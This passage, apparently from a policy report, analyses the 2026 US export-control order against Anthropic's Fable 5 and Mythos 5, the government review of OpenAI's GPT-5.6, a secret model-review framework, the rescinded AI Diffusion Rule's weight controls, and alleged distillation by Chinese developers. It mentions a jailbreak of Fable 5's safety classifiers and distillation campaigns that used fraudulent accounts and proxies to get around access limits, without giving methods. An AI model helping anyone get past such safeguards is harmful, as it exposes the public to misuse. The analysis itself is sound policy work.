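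The Harvard essay also objects that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. This objection is weaker, because a risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence *user* is enough by itself, whatever the user does with it. The regulation names several such users, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. It does define military-intelligence *uses* narrowly, as building, operating or maintaining weapons and similar military items for a military intelligence body, so writing an attack on a bank's network might not qualify.

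The ECRA provision looks like a better fit at first. It authorises interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which is what Lutnick did. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

A few lines earlier, the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* applies interim controls to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public notice and comment. This is a difficulty for the government because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for three days. The government could argue that it had earlier identified a broader category of AI that includes them, but no published account of the letter mentions one.

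Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using it to control anything described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), part of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions law. That provision protects "informational materials", such as publications and films. If a court decided that an AI model's answers are informational materials, Commerce couldn't use section 4817 to control them. The Harvard essay presents this protection as a limit that sanctions law has and the export regulations lack, which is right for the military-intelligence rule but not for section 4817.

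### What leaves the country when someone sends a prompt

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. The request goes to a server in the United States, the model runs there, and the programmer receives an answer, but the weights stay on the server. If Anthropic copied the weights to a Canadian data centre to serve customers there, the copying would be an export, whether or not anyone then sent a prompt.

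If the programmer flies to Seattle for a week and keeps working, nothing crosses a border any more. The government then has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, so the outcome depends on what "release" means.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, the section of the EAR that defines the term, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone passes the technology or code to them in speech or writing. When BIS overhauled its definitions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), it explained, in remarks the Harvard essay quotes, that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. For example, a foreign visitor who walks past a jet engine in a factory hasn't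 received its design. A theoretical chance of getting at the technology isn't a release either, because it doesn't reveal anything.

A Fable 5 customer sees less than the visitor does, because the weights, architecture and source code all stay hidden. The customer learns what the model can do, much as a passenger learns that an engine can lift a plane.

The regulations also cover "access information", such as a password that unlocks an encrypted file. Anyone who causes a release by supplying the password needs the same permission as someone who supplies the file. An account on Fable 5 lets its holder use the weights without seeing them, so supplying one causes no release, though the government might compare the account to such a password.

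BIS had long taken this view of cloud software. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS treated remote use of software, without any transfer of technology or source code, as not an export. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the firm wrote in late June. They aren't binding on every point. BIS warns in its regulations that an advisory opinion is not a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. Still, the opinions show how BIS had read its rules for years, and Lutnick gave no reason in his letter for reading them differently.

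### Control of the weights

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, particular dangerous outputs, and any use of the model. The legal case for controlling the weights is much stronger than for controlling the other two.

Giving someone abroad a copy of the weights is clearly an export. The Harvard essay agrees that letting a foreign employee work directly with the weights is probably a release of technology. An order limited to the weights would have raised questions about its worldwide scope and the lack of an interagency process, but not about whether an export had taken place.

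The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A company could argue that model weights belong in the same category because they are also machine-readable numbers that people can't easily interpret. Neither Rozenshtein nor the Harvard essay takes that view, and the argument would help only inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

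A control on weights would have done very little about the jailbreak, because it would not cover ordinary customers or foreign employees who only type questions into Fable 5, as customers do. Rozenshtein also warns that such a control would make it very hard for American AI companies to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

### Control of dangerous outputs

The government has a more interesting argument based on what the model writes. The EAR defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items, including some tools for conducting cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggests that if Fable 5 gave a foreign user the information needed to build such a tool, the answer itself might be controlled technology. This argument avoids the problem with "release" because the user receives the answer, and if the user is abroad, the answer leaves the country.

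This argument is quite strong for a single dangerous answer. A consultant who emailed the same text to a foreign client might need a licence, and it would be strange if a company could avoid that requirement by having a model write the text.

This argument is a much weaker defence of Lutnick's letter. It requires someone to name the controlled item that the information is necessary for, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick didn't. The Harvard essay adds that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention outputs. Most of the answers Lutnick feared did not exist when he signed it. A customer who might later ask for an exploit, and might get one, has only potential access to it, and BIS had said that potential access is not a release.

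The EAR also doesn't cover most of what Fable 5 writes. It excludes published information and information that doesn't meet its definition of "technology", so a control on outputs can't cover a recipe or a contract. The Amazon report that prompted the order would have been a weak test case because it contained only known or planted flaws and one exploit demonstration, which Anthropic says a range of weaker models could also write.

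A lawful control on outputs would therefore closely resemble a requirement to run good filters. Anthropic would have to keep a defined set of answers from foreigners, and its compliance would depend on how well its safety classifiers worked. Mayer Brown mentions a similar reading of the letter, in which BIS was worried about the models' offensive output and wasn't claiming power over AI models in general.

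### Control of any use at all

The letter, as Commerce applied it, went furthest and has the least support in existing rules. It treated every foreign user as the recipient of an export, whatever they used the model for. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before applied export controls to a model as such, as distinct from its source code or weights. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm traces the word back to at least 1996, so it can't have referred to anything like Fable 5.

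If a prompt is an export, companies that have never thought of themselves as exporters could break the law. For example, an American company whose billing software calls Fable 5 could do so when a Brazilian accountant in its Chicago office uses the software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to trace every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent that might call either model.

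The government could try to justify such a broad control by pointing to distillation. If a rival can rebuild much of Fable 5 by training on enough of its answers, then access does give away the technology, though slowly. Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss that argument because it has often warned about foreign laboratories doing this. It is unclear whether distillation worried officials in June. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) traces the idea to the single-sourced report about a China-linked group and Mythos.

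The Harvard essay answers the distillation argument with a comparison to object code. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, though the work is slow and difficult, and BIS still excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. If sharing a finished program doesn't count as releasing its source code despite that possibility, it's hard to see why a chat should count as releasing the model because someone could distill it.

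This reply is good but incomplete, because BIS excluded object code by regulation and could treat AI models differently in a new one. Until it does, distillation seems to justify limits on bulk use much better than a ban on everyone, since training a rival model takes far more answers than an ordinary customer requests.

### Acting before the facts are clear

Some export lawyers found the government's position convincing for a more practical reason. Loveless (2026) argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant for. On this view, if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners serious hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export at once and argue about the technical merits later.

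Rozenshtein thinks the government would need this kind of preventive argument to justify a blanket ban, because only doubts about the classifiers give it a reason to restrict harmless requests along with dangerous ones. If the classifiers fail often enough, nobody can predict which foreign user will obtain an exploit, so only an order covering all foreign users would be safe.

The regulation allows caution. "Unacceptable risk" is a preventive standard, and an official who waited for proof of harm would be applying it wrongly. But caution is relevant only to how serious the risk is, not to whether a transaction is an export. Loveless assumes that a foreigner using Fable 5 receives a deemed export, which is the point in dispute.

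The preventive argument also depends on what officials compare the model with. Hoefer distinguishes controls based on what a model adds to an adversary's existing tools (incremental risk) from controls that apply whenever a model can do something sensitive (capability). Anthropic's defence, that weaker models found the same flaws, helps only under the incremental approach. The regulation Lutnick cited doesn't specify a baseline, so officials could lawfully have ignored the comparison. Hoefer suspects that agencies will drift towards the capability approach because it is easier to administer. He also gives the best reason for it, that a government can't take a capability back once it has spread.

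### Published software and the House bill

The EAR exempts published software, and the Harvard essay calls this "a plausible out" for Anthropic because the company had made Fable 5 so widely available. The argument looks weak, since hundreds of millions of people could use the model but none could obtain a copy. It also conflicts with Anthropic's better argument, which is that customers never receive the technology. If that is true, Anthropic can hardly have published it to them.

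The exemption for published software is more useful as a fallback. If the government is right that using a model means receiving its technology, then Anthropic gave that technology to the general public on 9 June, three days before the letter, and the exemption may be relevant. The government would need to explain how giving users access could transfer the technology without publishing it. It might point to the terms that customers accept or to the parts of the model that they never see, but the second answer would undermine its claim that users receive the technology. This argument would not help with Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

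The House had also acted as though Commerce lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a judgement that BIS needed new authority. The vote is reasonable evidence that many people in Washington believed this, but one chamber's vote doesn't determine the meaning of a law passed in 2018, and legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power that may already exist.

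The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which rest on a different law, IEEPA, already cover certain "cloud-based services". According to the Harvard essay, IEEPA would have been an even weaker legal basis for restricting Fable 5. IEEPA protects informational materials, and Treasury has no equivalent of an "is informed" letter. The existing order on foreign threats to American information technology was also designed for imports.

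### Plausible, or novel and uncertain

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The two assessments are closer than they sound. Rozenshtein was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and was partly contrasting the order with the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he considered legally dubious. He found a real statute and an established procedure behind the order, but he also wrote that it was far from clear that remote use of a model is an export.

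By the time the Harvard essay appeared, it was public knowledge which provisions Lutnick had cited and that he had targeted the models, not dangerous outputs. That removed much of the support for Rozenshtein's most promising theory. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay can both be right, since Commerce had the power to send such a letter and probably had grounds to worry about military intelligence, but under the rules in force in June, it had a weak case for treating an ordinary foreign customer as the recipient of an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise described the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover the mere use of a model.

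### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued over the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion's software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside, and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

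Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what ECRA and IEEPA allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers are protected informational materials. Because the Canadian developers worked from outside the United States, the court could have considered whether answering a prompt sent from abroad is an export without first interpreting the deemed-export rule.

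The court never reached the question. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Legion dropped the case after access returned. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms this. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that any company building on American AI still faces the same threat of sudden disruption until policymakers set clear rules. She was speaking for the side that had sued, but nothing in the outcome would prevent another such letter. When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, he did not concede that Commerce had lacked the power to act. He wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for exports and deemed exports of the two models, which implies that one had been required before.

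### The questions from Congress

Four members of the House had raised the legal problems with Lutnick on 18 June. Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) identifies them as Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. Their letter, Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June.

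Several of the questions addressed the weakest parts of the government's case. The members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip it. They wanted to know the facts behind the finding of a military-intelligence risk and who did the technical evaluations. They asked whether other available models, including downloadable ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before sending the order, and whether other developers should expect similar letters.

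Commerce doesn't appear to have published a reply. On the day of the deadline, Lutnick instead sent Anthropic the letter that partly restored Mythos 5. The closest thing to an answer came at the House budget hearing in July, when BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the letter hadn't needed an interagency review.

That may be enough of an answer for the military-intelligence rule, which doesn't require such a process before BIS sends a letter. It doesn't address section 4817, under which the interagency work and public comment period come earlier, when the government identifies the technology it wants to control. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained at the same hearing that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. S&P Global reported that Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release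 of frontier models. But he also told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

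## Government testing before release and the limited launch of GPT-5.6

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after the model went on sale. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, before its public release. OpenAI agreed, and officials never sent a legal order. The White House and its critics disagree about whether the company could realistically have refused.

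### From voluntary tests to an executive order

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. AI Law Wiki (2026) notes that these agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

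Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April made officials want something more formal. President Trump withdrew one version of an executive order over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed another version on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. It cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

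In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework. The classified benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is over the threshold, after consulting other officials. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, a model could be dangerously good at biology and still not be covered.

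The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order allows the government access up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Press reports, including Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, usually describe this as 30 days before public release. The public may wait considerably longer than 30 days if the partners then get a period of their own.

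Trump also included a disclaimer that nothing in that section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, so it doesn't ban licensing under other laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick didn't contradict it when he required a licence for Fable 5 ten days later, because he relied on export law, but he surprised people who had read the disclaimer as a promise. A company couldn't have enforced it anyway, since the order ends with the usual statement that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

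### What officials asked of OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch. The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but it didn't expect to need officials' approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The White House's science and technology office and its national cyber director's office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and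 approved the model.

OpenAI's own results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of three versions, roughly matched Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test while writing about a third as much output. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's April model, though, not the Mythos 5 behind Fable's filters. When OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below "Critical" on its own cyber risk scale.

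No public account of the request mentions a jailbreak. OpenAI had run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. That is a lot of computing, but the company didn't say in its launch post how many jailbreaks it found or how hard they were to find, so readers can infer very little about the results.

### The launch and how access widened

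On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. The company wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Altman told staff in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access customer by customer. Altman's description implies much more government control, and it is more believable because it was less convenient for everyone involved.

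OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. It said it was going along with the request because doing so seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI said it was widening the preview globally and would launch all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published CAISI's results or any conditions attached to the wider launch.

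Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

### A request before launch and an order after it

Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it ignored Lutnick's letter, whereas OpenAI had received a request from two offices that don't issue licences. Customers were also affected differently. Fable 5's customers lost a product they had already started building on, while most of OpenAI's customers had to wait two weeks for a new model.

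The GPT-5.6 limit was softer than Lutnick's letter but in one respect broader, because it kept out everyone who wasn't on the list, whatever their nationality. The letter restricted foreigners, and Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

The two cases also rested on different kinds of evidence. Amazon's researchers had reported a specific technique against Fable 5, which other testers could try to reproduce and Anthropic could try to block. With GPT-5.6, officials were worried about what the model could do and whether its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had no particular finding to rebut or flaw to fix, so the officials had to decide for themselves how much testing was enough. Their concern was still reasonable before a launch, and testing first is surely better than pulling a model from hundreds of millions of people.

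The request to OpenAI weakens the theory that the government acted against Fable 5 purely out of hostility to Anthropic. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that people had wondered since 12 June whether Anthropic was a special case, and that the news about OpenAI settled the question. It settles only part of the question, because the government spoke with OpenAI in advance but sent Anthropic a letter on a Friday afternoon.

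### The framework nobody can photograph

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the order's August deadline, and officials went through it with a group of companies on 4 August. They have not published it. Sources told Axios that officials wouldn't let the companies scan or photograph the final document (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

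Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models (those whose weights are not public) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. Several officials from different agencies take part in each review. During the 30 days, the model must be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" get only limited access.

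It isn't clear whose employees the rule refers to, and outsiders can't settle this without the text. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean the developer's own staff, which would seriously restrict companies that use unreleased models for their own research. It could also mean government employees, since Trump's order requires protection against insiders misusing the access.

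The framework does not currently cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for a voluntary scheme, because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese and their makers have little reason to seek Washington's approval. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials could add open models later.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found for a narrower version of the request.

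The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises that list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first dates from 25 June, the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch and more than a month before the framework was finished. This fits Altman's account of customer-by-customer approval and suggests that officials were choosing partners before they had settled the rules for doing so.

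The government's main ground for withholding the framework is national security, and it now cites the exemption for classified information. That seems inconsistent with what a White House official told Axios in August: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Perhaps only parts of the document are classified, or officials classified it later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

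### Checking an assessment without the test

It makes sense to keep the benchmark itself secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on published test questions, and the questions might reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers most valuable. These reasons don't explain why the procedure has to be secret too, since publishing who makes the decision, how long it can take and whether a developer can contest it would not help hackers.

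If an official says that a model is too dangerous to release, outsiders currently can't find out what the threshold was, how close the result came to it, or which tools or rival models the testers compared the model with. A reassuring verdict is equally hard to check. CAISI might once have provided some of this information, but *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report that the administration told a Commerce-affiliated testing body to stop publishing its reports on leading models. The developer's own staff are therefore best placed to check an assessment, but they have a commercial interest in the answer and may see only what officials think appropriate.

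Secrecy also affects companies that weren't invited. People in the industry told Semafor that some may not volunteer a model because they don't know what they would be agreeing to (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Nolan reports that smaller developers fear customers will come to prefer models that seem to have the government's approval.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

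Critics with different politics have called the arrangement a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, published an essay on the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch describing "de facto involuntary licensing". FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects mainly that nobody knows how to qualify and that officials themselves don't seem to know which safety practices would satisfy them. In July, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

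Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of the argument. He wrote both the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the October Lawfare essay *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so the two shouldn't count as independent sources. In Conner's view, no single step created a licensing system, but officials now set the standards, choose who gets early access and influence when the public gets a model. OpenAI had just watched the government take Anthropic's models off the market, so its consent wasn't really free.

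Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to a president having this power in secret. For instance, officials could clear the Republican National Committee for early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the messages that would show who got access are among the records the government is withholding.

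The administration says that participation is voluntary and that the order authorises no licence requirement. This describes the order correctly, and no published rule required OpenAI to wait. But companies seem to have less choice than this suggests, because Jeffrey Kessler warned in July that BIS can restrict the models of companies that don't follow the order's route. That threat makes the process fairly close to compulsory. No company appears to have declined a request and launched anyway, which would be the clearest test of whether participation is voluntary.

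"Licensing" may make the arrangement sound more secure than it is. A licence normally gives its holder some security because the authority needs a reason to revoke it. Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to launch Fable 5, but it lost the model within four days.

### Bills that would put the process into law

Members of Congress have introduced bills that would write oversight of frontier models into law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place that oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan quotes one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, arguing that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Conner calls that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to address some of the problems he describes.

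The amount of evidence needed to block a model matters at least as much as who can block it. After an inconclusive test, a model can be kept off the market if developers need prior approval, but it may be released if the regulator has to act to stop it. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts, but he doesn't propose how strong the government's evidence should be. A judge reviewing an order like the one against Fable 5 would need to know whether a single narrow bypass was enough to justify it, or whether officials had to show that the bypass gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

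## The control on model weights that was never enforced

The order against Fable 5 and the request to OpenAI both limited who could use a model that stayed on its developer's servers. The US government has put model weights themselves on the Commerce Control List only once, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026.

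Most of the rule concerned chips, but its official text, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also explains why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights. The designs and code behind AI models are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so the trained weights are the part a rival would find hardest to replace. BIS thought sending weights abroad always raised the risk of theft or diversion, even if the recipient was a trusted company in an allied country.

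### What entry 4E091 covered

BIS listed the weights under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations), according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). The count included both the main training run and any later training.

Published weights were exempt because the export regulations don't cover published technology. BIS also let open models raise the threshold for closed ones, evidently because it saw little point in restricting a model when anyone could download an equally good one. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, shows that the entry didn't apply to a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was therefore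 10^26 operations or the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

The second number would have been hard to determine, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. A developer could classify its own model or ask BIS for a ruling.

The control also didn't cover models that companies built by further training an open model, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

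Under the exemption, a developer could publish its weights worldwide without a licence, but it needed one to send the same file privately to a company in Brazil. This had limited practical effect because developers rarely publish their most valuable models.

### Applying the threshold to a model

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

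Take an illustrative closed model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is 10% below the threshold of 10^26, so its developer could export the weights without a licence under this entry. If the developer then used another 20% on later training, the total would reach 1.08 × 10^26 and the model would be controlled. But if matching the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the control would no longer apply.

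Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. If this model used 50 billion parameters per token, its main training run would take about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold, although the file of weights would be just as big. The threshold measures how much computing was used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

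### Who could receive the weights

Companies needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but an exception covered 18 favoured destinations: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company based there could receive weights without a licence, provided it had no parent company from outside the list. American companies and companies from the favoured destinations could also store weights in most other countries if the facility met security conditions. They could not do so in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, which include China.

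Companies from anywhere else needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. A bank in India therefore faced much the same restrictions on obtaining weights as a company in Beijing. The rule also applied to weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips.

BIS avoided two of the problems that came up in June 2026. It exempted permanent employees of American companies from the deemed-export rule for these weights, so a developer could have kept its foreign researchers at work. It also did not restrict hosted access. Its guidelines for approved overseas data centres state that providing access to models through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for software to call a hosted model, is "not prohibited".

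The security conditions required a facility to meet the US government's strict FedRAMP High standard for cloud services and to have an outside assessor certify this every year. The server area could have no windows, and the facility needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator had to vet staff, run a programme against insider threats and keep weights on devices that held no other organisation's data.

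The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to narrow, carefully reviewed functions. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes. Copying that in six months requires only about 127 kilobytes a second, so almost any useful connection would have come under the stricter requirement.

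### The end of the rule, and what governs weights now

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025 and with its security conditions in January 2026. Shortly before the first date, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule.

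The notice took 18 months and came as part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule scheduled for publication on 19 November 2026 and effective that day. BIS states there that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so there is no enforcement record to show whether the control on weights would have worked.

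Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could in principle have cited it against Fable 5. He relied on two other provisions instead. The entry would have been a poor fit anyway, because it covers model weights, which customers never receive.

No dedicated control on weights seems to have replaced the entry. The main changes BIS lists in the November rule concern chips and the use of chips over the internet. Unpublished weights are still subject to the general export regulations, so a company can't freely send them to an embargoed country or to a military-intelligence user. BIS can also send a developer an "is informed" letter, as it did in June. But a developer probably no longer needs a licence to send weights to an ordinary commercial customer in most countries.

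### Theft and open release

A model's abilities can spread without anyone applying for an export licence. Theft is the most direct way because the thief gets the whole model, and a 2-terabyte model fits on a portable drive.

Export law offers limited protection against the theft of model weights, since it relies on people applying for a license and a thief won't. The useful part of the AI Diffusion Rule was its security conditions, but these applied to facilities abroad, so the rule would have done little to protect weights on American servers.

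Open release spreads abilities just as completely, and the rule deliberately allowed it. Once a developer publishes its weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Distillation is a less direct way to copy a model. A developer trains its own model on the original model's answers, without obtaining the original weights. The result is an imitation whose quality depends on which answers the developer collects and how well it uses them. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about rivals who distil those models secretly and without permission.

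### The allegations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Just Security reports that Google described similar attempts against its Gemini models.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation on 23 February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell it.

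Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers and attributes new campaigns to seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Accounts described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one proxy network |
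| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | No figure | No figure | No figure |

These figures don't show how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Both companies collected exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say what share of the forwarded requests either one kept. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell how much traffic came from each company.

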